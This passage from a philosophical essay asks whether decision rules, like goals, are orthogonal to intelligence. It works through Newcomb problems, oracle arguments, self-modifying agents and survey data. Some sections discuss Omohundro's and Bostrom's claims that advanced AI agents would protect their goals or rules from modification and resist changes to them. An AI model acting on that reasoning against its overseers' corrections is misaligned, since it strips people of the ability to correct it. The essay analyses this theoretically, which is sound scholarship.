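Replacing either an agent's goal or its decision rule changes its behaviour. The agent's success is measured against its goal, so only replacing the goal also changes the standard of success.

To write this out, let S(V; G, D) be the expected value, measured by goal V, of what happens when an agent has goal G and rule D. If a new rule D′ replaces D, the change in the agent's success is:

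S(G; G, D′) − S(G; G, D)

Both terms use the same goal as the standard. If a new goal G′ replaces G, comparing the agent's success by its own goal before and after means comparing S(G; G, D) with S(G′; G′, D), which use different standards. The gain from adopting a goal has to be measured by the original one:

S(G; G′, D) − S(G; G, D)

For the first firm, this is 18 − 16 = 2. By the new manager's standard, the result is worth 18 + 3 × 6 = 36, but it would make no sense to subtract the original 16 from this and say that the firm has gained 20. The new manager would also prefer this result to the one a manager who cared only about profit would get, which is worth 16 + 3 × 4 = 28 by the same standard. But approval from an agent with the new goal is only a weak reason to adopt that goal, because such an agent will nearly always be glad that another capable agent shares it.

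These definitions should also give sensible answers when an agent hasn't agreed to the change. Suppose an intruder alters the sand-counting machine overnight. The table shows what the machine can expect to achieve the next day.

| Intruder's change | Machine's goal afterwards | Grains counted | Digits computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Count sand | 900 | 0 |
| Replaces the goal | Compute pi | 0 | 1,000 |
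| Replaces the rule with random choice | Count sand | 450 | 500 |

By its original goal, the machine with the new goal has lost 900 grains. It still plans just as well, and by its new goal it does as well as possible. It would judge the change to be a loss before the intrusion and an improvement afterwards. The machine with the new rule still has the goal of counting sand but expects to count half as much, so it would judge its change to be a loss both before and after.

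Consent makes no difference to the calculation. If someone who ran his own firm involuntarily acquired a taste for output, his profit would still rise from 16 to 18 if his rival could see the change, and fall to 13.75 if the rival couldn't. But consent may matter to whether anyone benefits. An owner who hires a manager with a different goal still wants profit, so he benefits from the gain. If an agent's own goal changes completely, there may be nobody left who cares about the gain.

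The definition for rules doesn't settle the causalist's question of how much credit an agent deserves for an outcome. The case of the firms also gives causalists some support. A firm that wants only profit earns less than it would with a different goal, because of how its rival responds to what it wants, but few people would call it unintelligent for that reason. A causalist can say the same of a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, which loses money because of how the predictor responds to its rule. A one-boxer can answer that the firm could have earned 18 while still wanting only profit, if it had used a rule that took its rival's prediction into account. On that view, the firm's lower profit is another cost of using CDT.

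## Armstrong's oracle argument applied to decision rules

Replacing one part of a program can damage the rest. Another of Armstrong's arguments for orthogonality avoids this risk by joining two finished systems, one that supplies the intelligence and one that supplies the goal. If the method works for goals, it might also combine high intelligence with any decision rule.

### Borrowing intelligence from an oracle

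The first system is an oracle, which Armstrong describes as a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world, such as what a policy is likely to cause. The second is an AI of ordinary human ability with some goal G. It asks the oracle what each of its possible acts could lead to, and picks the act that best achieves G. Armstrong concludes that the pair is a superintelligent AI with goal G. Anyone who thinks no superintelligence could have this goal must therefore think nobody can build an oracle.

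Armstrong finds that hard to believe, because every superintelligence has to predict the results of its actions. If orthogonality were false, only agents with certain goals could have this general skill, and they would lose it if their goals changed. He also gives a more extreme version, in which the adviser is a vast computer outside the universe that calculates the future from the laws of physics. Bostrom says that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence, which suggests that the human-level partner's limits may not matter much.

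To adapt the argument, suppose the human-level agent has decision rule D. It lists its options, asks the oracle about each one, and uses D to choose. If this works for every sensible rule, the parallel thesis is true for those rules. But the agent now has to phrase its question more carefully. When only the goal changes, the agent can ask the same question every time, so Armstrong doesn't need to say exactly what the question means.

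### Two meanings of one question

In Newcomb's problem, the question "what happens if I take both boxes?" has two readings. Someone whose neighbour never turns off his porch light might say that if the light is off, there has been a power cut, but she wouldn't say that if he were to turn it off, there would be a power cut. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* uses this distinction to explain how EDT and CDT differ. An EDT agent supposes that it does take both boxes and asks what is then likely to be true, while a CDT agent asks what taking both boxes would cause.

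The table gives the oracle's answers when the predictor is 99% accurate and the oracle currently assigns probability q to the closed box being full.

| Question | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT: "If I do this, how much will I get?" | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |
| CDT: "If I were to do this, how much would I get?" | q × \$1,000,000 | q × \$1,000,000 + \$1,000 |

One oracle can answer both questions. Everitt and colleagues, for instance, compute both answers from a single causal model. The oracle's skill at forecasting doesn't determine which question the agent should ask, so a CDT agent and an EDT agent can consult the same oracle and choose differently. The parallel thesis succeeds to that extent.

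The two questions sometimes have the same answer for one of the acts. A CDT agent that is certain it will take both boxes expects \$11,000 from doing so on either reading, which is the figure *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calculates for it. The readings still give different values for taking only one box, the act the agent rejects.

An FDT agent has to determine how much it would get if its decision procedure returned "both boxes". Nobody has worked out in general what makes an answer correct, so it is unclear whether more intelligence would help the agent find the correct one.

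CDT agents also need a definition of "would". Gallow describes a bet that costs \$50 and pays \$150 if a fair coin lands heads. Before the agent decides, an oracle that can see the future says the coin will land tails. Some versions of CDT evaluate the bet using the coin's objective chance of landing heads. If that chance is still 50%, the bet's expected value is \$25 and these versions recommend it, even though the agent knows it will lose \$50. Gallow thinks CDT should hold fixed everything the choice doesn't affect, including how the coin lands, which would lead the agent to refuse the bet.

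The agent might try to avoid these difficulties by asking the oracle for the best plan. This would also help if the agent couldn't think of the best options itself. But the agent would then have to tell the oracle how to rank plans, and so which decision rule to apply.

### Advisers that answer only one question

Advisers less capable than Armstrong's oracle may not be able to answer every version of the question. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) argues that a learner that does what has worked well before ends up following EDT. If an adviser's records show what many earlier players of Newcomb's game chose and earned, the averages will be close to \$990,000 for taking one box and \$11,000 for taking both, whichever question the agent meant to ask. The result depends on the records, however. The learning programs that Bell and colleagues studied had records only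 of their own past choices, in which taking both boxes looked better.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that organisations consult betting markets before making decisions. The market prices reflect traders' estimates of how well things will go if the organisation makes a certain decision. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he discusses a bias that arises when traders set these prices before the organisation receives information that could affect its decision.

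Suppose a firm will close a factory only if a private report is bad. If the report is good, the firm keeps the factory open and is worth \$100 million. If the report is bad, the firm is worth \$60 million with the factory open and \$65 million with it closed. The market will correctly value the firm at \$100 million if the factory stays open and \$65 million if it closes. Closing then appears to cost the firm \$35 million, although after a bad report, the only case in which the firm would close the factory, it would gain \$5 million. An EDT agent that had read the report would not be misled, because it would take the report into account as well as the decision.

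### An oracle that knows too much

An oracle that has seen inside the closed box gives the same answers to the CDT and EDT questions. Once the contents are known, taking both boxes always pays more, so an EDT agent that hears these answers takes both, as a CDT agent would. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the EDT agent averages \$11,000 instead of the \$990,000 it would average without the oracle.

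An oracle that knows what the agent will choose causes a different problem. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act, so if the oracle is certain that the agent won't take one box, conditioning on that act means dividing by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every act a probability above zero. Schwarz makes a related point about judging acts in light of all the facts, known and unknown. Given those facts, it still makes sense to ask what would happen if someone did something they won't do, but it arguably makes no sense to ask what will happen if they do it. If so, an oracle that knew all the facts could answer a CDT agent's question about every option, but an EDT agent's question only about the option it will take.

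Hoang distinguishes an agent's epistemic system, which forms its beliefs, from its decision system. On his account, Newcomb's problem arises when an observer can predict the agent better than the agent's own epistemic system can. Attaching an oracle improves the epistemic system and may remove the ignorance that made the two rules disagree. For the rules to still disagree, an EDT agent has to ask for a forecast that leaves out some of the oracle's information.

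A causalist could argue that the oracle's knowledge favours CDT. Gallow describes two boxes that each contain \$100 if a predictor expected the player to take the left one, and \$10 if it expected the right. An EDT agent would pay up to \$90 to take the left box. A friend who could see inside would think this a waste, because both boxes hold the same amount. Gallow suggests that when an agent can change its beliefs about something but not the thing itself, it should consider how its options would look to someone better informed. In Newcomb's problem, an oracle that can see the money would always rate taking both boxes \$1,000 higher than taking only the closed one. Evidentialists can reply that agents who follow such advice usually find the closed box empty.

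### When information lowers earnings

The EDT agent's loss is surprising because free information normally can't make an agent expect to do worse. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out and extends. Suppose a \$100 prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. Guessing is worth \$50 on average, and looking first is worth \$100. More generally, an informed agent can always do what it would have done anyway, and it changes its mind only if another act looks better. If g(k, j) is the value of act j when the agent learns k, multiplied by the probability of learning k, then

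Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

On the left, the agent chooses after learning k. On the right, it has to choose one act beforehand.

The proof assumes that getting the information doesn't change what the agent wants to know about. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He is sure it is dry because he tested it earlier by lighting it, which used it up.

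For an EDT agent, deciding to look into the closed box is evidence that the box is empty, even though looking doesn't change its contents. Skyrms concludes that the agent will refuse a free look, so Good's theorem fails for EDT. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a version in which experimenters will reveal the contents unless the agent pays them \$1. The EDT agent pays, and at 99% accuracy it would pay up to \$979,000 to stay ignorant.

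Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds for CDT, provided the information is free and tells the agent only about the state of the world. A CDT agent takes both boxes either way, so it doesn't care whether it looks. A UDT agent can adopt the policy of taking one box whatever it sees. The table gives average earnings if the predictor is 99% accurate in every case.

| Rule | Agent doesn't know the contents | Oracle reports the contents |
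|---|---|---|
| CDT | \$11,000 | \$11,000 |
| EDT | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |
| UDT | \$990,000 | \$990,000 |

In the 1% of rounds where the predictor is wrong, the UDT agent's policy makes it take the closed box and leave \$1,000 behind, even though it knows that the box is empty.

Newcomb's predictor also violates an assumption that Bostrom points out in a footnote, that other agents can't see into the agent. Many more ordinary situations violate it too, and in some of them information can hurt even a CDT agent. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses can make acquiring information harmful. For example, a farmer may be unable to buy hail insurance once insurers know that he has asked an oracle about the weather. This harms him whichever decision rule he follows, whereas in Newcomb's problem only the EDT agent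 is worse off for looking.

Isaacs and Levinstein also describe a case in which an EDT agent pays to make its information worse, although nobody is predicting it. Kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner or free him. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that is red 90% of the time if he faces torture and 10% of the time if he doesn't. When he sees red, he can pay \$1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. He forgets each round afterwards, and is certain that he always makes the same choice. In one version, his probability of torture on seeing red is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does. An EDT agent therefore pays, unlike a CDT or FDT agent, although paying only adds false alarms and doesn't affect the coin.

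Isaacs and Levinstein think this shows that EDT is flawed. If they are right, an agent could understand its situation perfectly and still use that understanding badly because of its decision rule. They acknowledge that EDT's answer would plausibly change if a choice had to remain attractive once the agent knew it was about to make that choice, but they doubt that such requirements are justified.

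### Predicting well and succeeding

The oracle argument gives different results for the two definitions of intelligence. Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An oracle can supply skill at prediction to an agent with almost any decision rule, but the rule determines how the agent uses the predictions. Armstrong asks whether an agent "can effectively achieve its goals in general situations". By that standard, an oracle that reveals too much can make an EDT agent less effective in Newcomb's problem, even though it improves the agent's forecasts.

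Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong can define intelligence by prediction alone, because even with an oracle's help, an agent that minimises expected utility would fail at its goal with superhuman reliability. Bostrom wants to know what advanced systems would do, and is concerned about those powerful enough to strongly influence the world. He also argues that agents with many different final goals would pursue similar means, such as acquiring resources. This argument requires agents that can act effectively on their forecasts. Armstrong defines intelligence by results from the start, and he warns designers that an efficient AI need not have good goals.

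But neither needs an agent that does as well as possible in every problem. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the money EDT agents can expect to win in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise. A CDT agent's losses in the same problems are similarly weak evidence of how well it would do elsewhere. With an oracle's help, a CDT agent could still outdo any human at research or business if few of its results depended on predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem.

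Even so, the oracle's advice could support the agent's goal but not its decision rule. If an agent asks which final goal it should have to achieve G, the answer will usually be G, apart from cases like Bostrom's exceptions. But the oracle may name a different rule from the one the agent uses when asked which decision rule would best achieve G.

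## Agents that choose the rule of their successors

An oracle can recommend a better decision rule, but a programmer or an agent still has to install it. An agent could do this by rewriting its own code or by building another agent to take over its work. The main argument against the convergence of goals is that such designers want a successor that shares their goal. They may have no reason to want it to use the same decision rule.

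### Why a goal survives redesign

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. (Bostrom finds the word misleading, because most people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so.) One is a drive to self-improve, which gives a system reason to work out exactly what its goals are. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. The program has to decide how much each game matters, and can record the answer in a utility function. Omohundro expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification, though he discusses some exceptions.

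If the sand-counting machine had to design its own replacement, it would build another sand counter, because a machine that computed pi would count no sand. Bostrom thinks that for software agents, preserving their final goals can matter more than survival. An agent that can switch bodies or copy itself exactly has little need to preserve any particular copy. If agents also swapped memories and skills, he suggests, it might make more sense to tell them apart by their final goals, and keeping a goal would then be a key part of surviving.

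Armstrong uses the same reasoning against convergence. If nearly all superintelligences ended up with one of a few goals, designers with other goals would keep failing to build AIs that shared them, despite having every reason to succeed. Designers who suspected this would try to prevent it, as an immoral designer would by programming its AI not to care about morality. Armstrong also thinks convergence is appealing partly because of how it is worded. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all extremely efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

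Designers also appear in Armstrong's argument that such agents can exist. AIXI cannot exist in our world, so he imagines an AIXI-like super-agent whose task is to design and train an AI that can. A super-agent with goal G would produce the real-world agent most effective at achieving G, and that agent would be highly intelligent and have goal G. The designer can be impossible because only its product has to exist. Anyone who denies that such a product could exist must believe that the super-agent would fail, and that a highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.

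### Putting a rule in place of the goal

Suppose the super-agent also has a decision rule, D. It wants the real-world agent to have goal G because an agent with that goal will pursue it. It has no similar reason to pass on D, because it wants the real-world agent to have whichever rule will achieve the most of G. Its desire to achieve G can therefore lead it to choose a different rule.

Bostrom's argument that agents will preserve their goals allows them to change their decision rules, because it applies only to final goals. He expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns more, and he counts better reasoning among the means that agents with very different final goals would pursue. If one decision rule served nearly every goal best, capable agents with all sorts of goals would have a reason to adopt it. Decision rules would then be more like money or good technology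 than like final goals.

Armstrong's test of wording gives a similar result, since it doesn't sound ridiculous that all extremely efficient algorithms would respond to a predictor in the same way. He also asks why, if agents didn't inherit their designers' goals, their goals should converge instead of scattering at random. Decision rules might converge because designers with different goals could all be trying to make the same improvement.

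But a designer has to use its existing rule to decide which new rule is best. Let V(D, D′) be the expected value, measured by goal G, that a designer with rule D calculates for installing rule D′. If the designer maximises, it keeps its own rule only when

V(D, D) ≥ V(D, D′) for every available D′

Two designers could therefore have the same goal and the same beliefs about the world, but rank the available rules differently.

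A machine that minimises expected utility is an extreme case. Suppose its goal is to count grains of sand, and it can choose the rule it will use tomorrow. Its expected count is 900 grains if it maximises, 450 if it chooses at random, and none if it minimises. It picks the rule with the lowest expected count, so it remains a minimiser. A machine that instead picked one of these three rules at random each night would eventually pick maximising or minimising, and then keep that rule. A machine that always takes the alphabetically first option would also keep its rule, because "alphabetical" comes before "causal" and "evidential". So an agent can keep choosing a rule that is hopeless for achieving its goal, and having a goal does not guarantee that it will move towards a rule that serves that goal.

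The super-agent could still build an agent with rule D if that were its task. Armstrong imagines a truthful, powerful being that tells a society to design an algorithm with goal G, promising great rewards for success and destruction for failure. The being could instead demand a CDT agent. The designers would then build the most capable CDT agent they could, whatever rule they used themselves. This supports the claim that highly capable CDT agents are possible, provided that a few weak spots are compatible with high intelligence. It doesn't support the same claim about the minimiser, which would defeat its own goal however well they built it. It also doesn't show that the CDT agent would keep its rule once it could rewrite itself.

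### A rewrite on Monday

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its decision procedure on Monday. Later in the week it will face two separate Newcomb problems, each with the usual prizes and a 99% accurate predictor. In Problem A, the predictor will read the agent's code on Tuesday, after any rewrite. In Problem B, the predictor made its forecast on Sunday, allowing for what the agent was likely to do on Monday. The table gives average earnings for agents that end up with each rule.

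| Rule after Monday | Problem A: prediction on Tuesday | Problem B: prediction on Sunday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CDT | \$11,000 | \$11,000 | \$22,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | \$990,000 | \$11,000 | \$1,001,000 |
| Consistent one-boxing | \$990,000 | \$990,000 | \$1,980,000 |

Son-of-CDT is the rule that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow. An agent that follows it takes one box in Problem A and both boxes in Problem B. On average, this agent earns about 45 times as much as an unmodified CDT agent, but only about half as much as an agent that always takes one box.

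The CDT agent prefers Son-of-CDT because of what its rewrite can cause. Tuesday's predictor will read the new code, so a rewrite that makes the agent take one box in Problem A will probably cause the predictor to fill that box. Sunday's prediction is already fixed. If r is the agent's probability that the closed box in Problem B is full, it calculates the following totals:

Unmodified CDT: \$12,000 + r × \$1,000,000

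Son-of-CDT: \$991,000 + r × \$1,000,000

Consistent one-boxing: \$990,000 + r × \$1,000,000

By the CDT agent's calculation, son-of-CDT earns \$1,000 more than consistent one-boxing, whatever r is. The agent knows that consistent one-boxers average nearly twice as much, but it thinks becoming one on Monday can't affect Sunday's prediction. This is the causalist's usual reply to the argument from earnings, applied to a choice between rules rather than boxes.

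An EDT agent uses a different r for each option. If it becomes a consistent one-boxer, r is 99%, because that choice is strong evidence that Sunday's predictor foresaw it. If it adopts a rule that takes both boxes in Problem B, r is only 1%. The EDT agent therefore compares \$1,980,000 with \$1,001,000 and chooses to be a consistent one-boxer. In this example it can leave its code alone, since it would already take one box in both problems.

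An EDT agent would rewrite itself if it expected someone to show it the contents of the closed boxes before it chose. Unmodified, it would then average only \$11,000 in each problem, so in both problems it would prefer on Monday to become an agent that takes one box whatever it sees. A CDT agent would want this change only in Problem A. So neither CDT agents nor EDT agents would always keep their own rule, and they would choose different successors.

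Son-of-CDT's choice depends on whether the rewrite can affect the prediction, not just on when the predictor makes it. If a predictor worked on Tuesday from a backup of Sunday's code, the rewrite would not affect its prediction, and Son-of-CDT would take both boxes.

### Rules that stay apart

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that would pay \$100 if a coin landed on one side gets \$10,000 if it lands on the other. This problem shows further differences between the successors. In the table, CDT and EDT agents choose their successors on Monday, and the predictor is reliable.

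| Timing | CDT's successor | EDT's successor | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction on Tuesday, toss on Wednesday | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Prediction on Sunday, toss on Wednesday | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Prediction and toss on Sunday, and the agent has seen the unlucky result | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

If the prediction has not been made yet, CDT and EDT agents both assign a value of \$4,950 to a policy of paying. If the prediction happened on Sunday, the CDT agent thinks the policy would cost it \$50 on average and gain it nothing, while the EDT agent still values the policy at \$4,950. If the agent already knows that the coin landed on the unlucky side, both calculate that paying would lose \$100.

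Self-modification can bring CDT and EDT agents closer to UDT without turning them into UDT agents. Ordinary expected utility theory recommends that an agent accept an offer to become, today, something that pays in tomorrow's counterfactual mugging. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* concludes from this that "full updatelessness is forced by reflective consistency", but the argument works only if the offer comes early enough. An agent may have good reason to make its successor ignore information that arrives later, but this doesn't give it a reason to ignore what it already knows.

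The successor's rule also depends on when the agent rewrites itself. If the CDT agent had to wait until Thursday, its successor would take both boxes in Problem A as well, because Tuesday's prediction would already be fixed. Two CDT agents with the same goal can therefore end up with different rules because one could rewrite itself earlier. If a new predictor examined the agent each day, every day of delay would cost the agent \$979,000 on average.

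In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depends on whether the agent is copied before or after it rewrites itself on Monday. If someone copies Son-of-CDT on Tuesday, the two copies cooperate and get 3 each, because the Monday agent foresaw that its rewrite would determine how both of them behaved. If someone copied the CDT agent on Sunday, each twin rewrites itself separately on Monday. Neither can cause the other to choose a cooperative rule, so each creates a successor that defects against the other twin, and they get 1 each.

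These differences may shrink in practice as old predictions go out of date. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 Newcomb problems and only one of the predictions was made before its rewrite. Son-of-CDT then averages about 0.1% less than a consistent one-boxer. But similar agents may exist in distant places that the rewrite can never affect, and if Son-of-CDT cares about what they do, it could disagree with EDT's successor forever.

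### Are rules more like values or beliefs?

Yudkowsky has said that there are "multiple fixpoints in decision theory", meaning rules that would choose themselves, according to Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His example is that CDT develops into Son-of-CDT rather than FDT. He compares rules to utility functions in this respect, as he does in his wiki entry.

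Commenters on a draft of Armstrong's paper had already debated what this implies for goals, and one thought Armstrong was too confident that goals wouldn't converge. The critic argued that people can improve their decision theory by philosophical reasoning and also tend to choose their goals that way, while a simple expected-utility maximiser does neither. A general philosophical ability might explain both, and different minds with enough of it might arrive at the same goal.

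Another commenter replied that an agent with a definite goal wouldn't further that goal by abandoning it as arbitrary. The critic answered that such an agent wouldn't use philosophy to change its decision theory either, which could limit its power. The reply was that a CDT agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem would change its rule, because that would serve its goal. The critic agreed, but said the successor would be limited and couldn't cooperate with agents who had lived before the rewrite.

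Both sides of the exchange made good points about decision rules. Wanting money is enough to make an agent abandon CDT, even if it has no interest in philosophy. But the same motive doesn't lead it to adopt FDT, because by CDT's calculations the last step would lose money. The exchange gives less support to the idea that goals converge, since an agent could reach a better rule through ordinary planning without ever questioning its goal.

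In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested that decision theory is probably more like values than like empirical beliefs, because CDT and EDT agents would rewrite themselves into different things. Another found this extremely unlikely, suggesting that greater intelligence would reliably lead agents to cooperate with their copies. The second participant did not expect complete convergence, but noted that beliefs don't always converge either. They speculated that rules might converge within separate classes, and that all the minds that actually come to exist might fall into a single class, but acknowledged that nobody had studied this.

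People who start with different beliefs can converge as evidence accumulates, as long as they haven't ruled out the truth completely. Suppose two people wonder whether a coin is fair or has heads on both sides. One starts with a probability of 1% that it is double-headed, and the other starts with 50%. After ten heads in a row, their probabilities rise to about 91% and 99.9%. Someone who started at zero would stay there no matter how many heads came up.

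Decision rules have no exact counterpart to the coin tosses. A CDT agent that watches one-boxers leave with more money learns nothing that it denied before. It changes its rule when it gets a chance to rewrite itself, and then only in ways it expects to have good effects. Agents often have reason to make such changes, so rules are less stable than goals. Agreement is also less likely than it is for beliefs, because CDT and EDT agents can share all their evidence and still choose different successors.

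### Whether competition would remove the difference

If some successors regularly lost to others, competition might leave only one kind of rule. Yudkowsky thinks Son-of-CDT would be vulnerable to agents that use logical decision theories, his name for the family that includes FDT and UDT. He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split \$10 and neither gets anything if the other player refuses.

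If the second player uses a logical decision theory and predictably refuses any offer below \$9.99, a CDT agent takes this policy as given. It offers \$9.99 and keeps one cent, because it would otherwise get nothing. It could build a successor that never offers more than \$5. But if it believes the other player has already decided to refuse low offers from any successor, it expects to gain nothing by doing so. It therefore builds a successor that also gives in, and that successor does the same when it builds its own.

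The argument assumes that the second player's policy doesn't respond to the rewrite. If that player would read the successor's code and accept \$5 from an agent that never offered more, a CDT agent would build such a successor, because doing so would cause the second player to accept. The argument also requires the second player to know that it is facing a descendant of a CDT agent. Critics have pointed out that the successor could hide its history, and have suggested that an agent that became powerful enough before any such rival existed could prevent one from appearing.

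Competition may therefore lead to convergence, but this isn't guaranteed. It would put pressure on Son-of-CDT only where rivals had made commitments that a rewrite couldn't change, and where agents met such rivals often enough for the losses to matter. Without that pressure, an agent might not rewrite itself. Bostrom adds that an agent may even prefer less intelligence if thinking uses too many resources. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock.

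### Agreement about what to build

Supporters of different decision theories may disagree less about which agents to build than about which choices are rational. In the discussion following *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Ben Garfinkel distinguished a criterion for rational decisions from a procedure for making them. The causal criterion, for example, counts a decision as rational only if it has the best expected effects. It doesn't follow that an agent should use CDT as its procedure, because installing a different procedure may have better effects.

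Garfinkel was fairly sympathetic to CDT, but he didn't think people should build AI systems that always act as it recommends. He knew of a few other supporters of CDT who seemed to agree, though he acknowledged that the sample was small. Causalists, evidentialists and supporters of UDT would all build a machine that takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and if they were building twins, they would all make them cooperate with each other. Garfinkel later became less sure how far this agreement extends, because the theories might recommend different designs in cases where cooperation doesn't depend on causal influence.

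Engineers with different decision rules might disagree about what to build in Problem B. A human engineer builds a machine on Monday, but a predictor studied the engineer on Sunday to decide whether to put money in the closed box. A causalist engineer wants the machine to take both boxes, since nothing she builds can affect the money. An evidentialist engineer wants it to take only the closed box. They would agree if the predictor waited to read the machine's code before deciding.

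Bensinger replied that the same standard should apply to decisions in brains and in machines. He thought it counted against CDT that a CDT agent would want to stop using it, and he found Son-of-CDT needlessly strange. In his example, a woman adopts Son-of-CDT on her twentieth birthday. She then considers similarities between her thinking and her friends' only if they developed after that date, ignoring those from their shared childhood.

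Garfinkel doubted that Son-of-CDT would take account of such similarities at all, because changing only herself wouldn't cause her friends to choose differently. That seems right if she and her friends merely read the same books after her birthday. But if her new way of thinking influenced theirs, CDT would count that influence as an effect of her change.

Garfinkel also denied that CDT is wrong just because it sometimes recommends using another procedure. Utilitarians often accept that people who constantly try to calculate the best act may produce worse results than people who follow simpler rules, and few philosophers consider this a decisive objection to utilitarianism. He thought it was a more serious problem that UDT sometimes recommends decisions that definitely make things worse. Bensinger answered that a general policy of never making such decisions would also make things worse.

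*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the disagreement is about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. This seems true of Garfinkel and Bensinger, who agree on many of the designs but not on whether a good design also shows how to choose rationally. Whether agents converge on a decision rule depends more on the designs than on that dispute, because engineers who think CDT is the correct theory of rational choice might still build very few machines that use it.

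### Armstrong's requirements for convergence

Armstrong lists five things that would have to be true of the vast majority of goals if goals converged. He thinks he has already shown the first two, and finds it very unlikely that the other three are also true. The table replaces the goal G with a decision rule D.

| Requirement for goals to converge | Result for decision rules |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence with goal G can exist. | Plausible for CDT, EDT and similar rules if a few weak spots are allowed, but not for rules like minimising. |
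| Some agent with goal G can build a superintelligence. | Plausible for the same rules, since an agent doesn't need to win Newcomb's problem to be a good engineer. |
| Any attempt by that agent to build a superintelligence with goal G will fail. | Not needed, because a CDT agent may not want its successor to use CDT. |
| It will fail even if it knows about the convergence and tries to avoid it. | Not needed, because a CDT agent that foresees the change may welcome it. |
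| An agent with goal G that improves itself cannot keep G. | Not needed, because an agent may be able to keep its rule but choose not to. |

The premises about what can exist therefore still hold for the restricted group of rules, but the premises that made convergence look implausible do not. Armstrong could argue that goals would converge only if capable designers repeatedly failed at what they were trying to do. That argument does not apply to decision rules, which could change because designers succeeded.

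His argument regains some of its force once an agent reaches a rule that recommends itself. If an agent using Son-of-CDT expects to achieve less of its goal after any further change of rule, it has a reason to resist such changes, and a capable agent should usually be able to. The same is true of a UDT agent. All agents would converge on one rule only if capable agents could settle on just one such rule, or if something like competition removed the others. The differences between the successors of CDT and EDT are evidence against there being just one, though it is still unknown how much those differences would matter to an advanced agent.

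A designer can also make almost any rule stable by including it in the agent's goal. On Monday, the CDT agent calculates that switching to Son-of-CDT is worth \$979,000 more than leaving its code alone. If it valued remaining a CDT agent at more than that, it would keep its rule and accept the loss. The usual argument for preserving goals would then apply to the rule as well. But this agent would no longer want only money, so its lower earnings would result partly from its goal, like those of the machine that collects cardboard boxes.

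## Decision rules among philosophers and language models

Armstrong's argument about designers concerns agents that nobody has built yet, but he also argues from agents that exist. Brilliant scientists have held very different moralities, so great ability, at least in humans, doesn't commit anyone to one set of goals. He adds that reinforcement, rewarding a system for some results and not others, could train a capable system towards any goal. One can try both arguments on decision rules, because philosophers have answered surveys about Newcomb's problem and researchers have tested and trained language models on similar problems.

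### What philosophers choose

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, last surveyed professional philosophers in 2020. According to its *Survey Results*, 1,071 of them gave an answer on Newcomb's problem. Of these, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two, and most of the rest gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

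Decision theorists favour two-boxing much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that sorts the answers by field, reports that 21% of 48 specialists favoured one box and 73% favoured two. The table also includes 2009 figures from another post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* The last column leaves out everyone who didn't pick a side.

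| Group | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxers among those who picked a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 18% | 16% | 47% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 21% | 31% | 60% |
| All respondents, 2020 | 31% | 39% | 56% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 21% | 73% | 78% |

PhilPapers warns against comparing the two years, because the surveys covered different populations. Within each year, the group with more training is more inclined to take both boxes.

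These figures lend some support to orthogonality for decision rules, though less than Armstrong's example of scientists lends to orthogonality for goals. The specialists presumably know all the standard arguments and still don't fully agree, so people can understand the dispute well and endorse different theories.

But a scientist's morality guides what he does, whereas a survey answer only shows which theory a philosopher endorses. As Garfinkel pointed out, a criterion for rational decisions is different from a procedure for making them. A philosopher may think two-boxing is rational and still make her own decisions by habit, like most people. Her success as a philosopher also hardly depends on predictors, so it is little evidence of how well her theory would serve her. One-boxers' answers are also ambiguous, since EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend one-boxing.

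When experts disagree, one side may still be wrong. Mathematicians may disagree about a conjecture until someone proves it, and more intelligent beings might settle Newcomb's problem in a similar way. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether far more capable agents would converge.

The survey doesn't support one proposed explanation for the disagreement, which is that academic decision theorists identify with their bodies, while the one-boxers on LessWrong identify with the algorithm that their brains run. People who think they are an algorithm would more naturally think that they control what a simulation of them does. But in the forum post's figures, 67% of 18 decision theorists took a psychological view of personal identity, compared with 44% of philosophers in the same group of departments.

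### Does understanding lead people to one answer?

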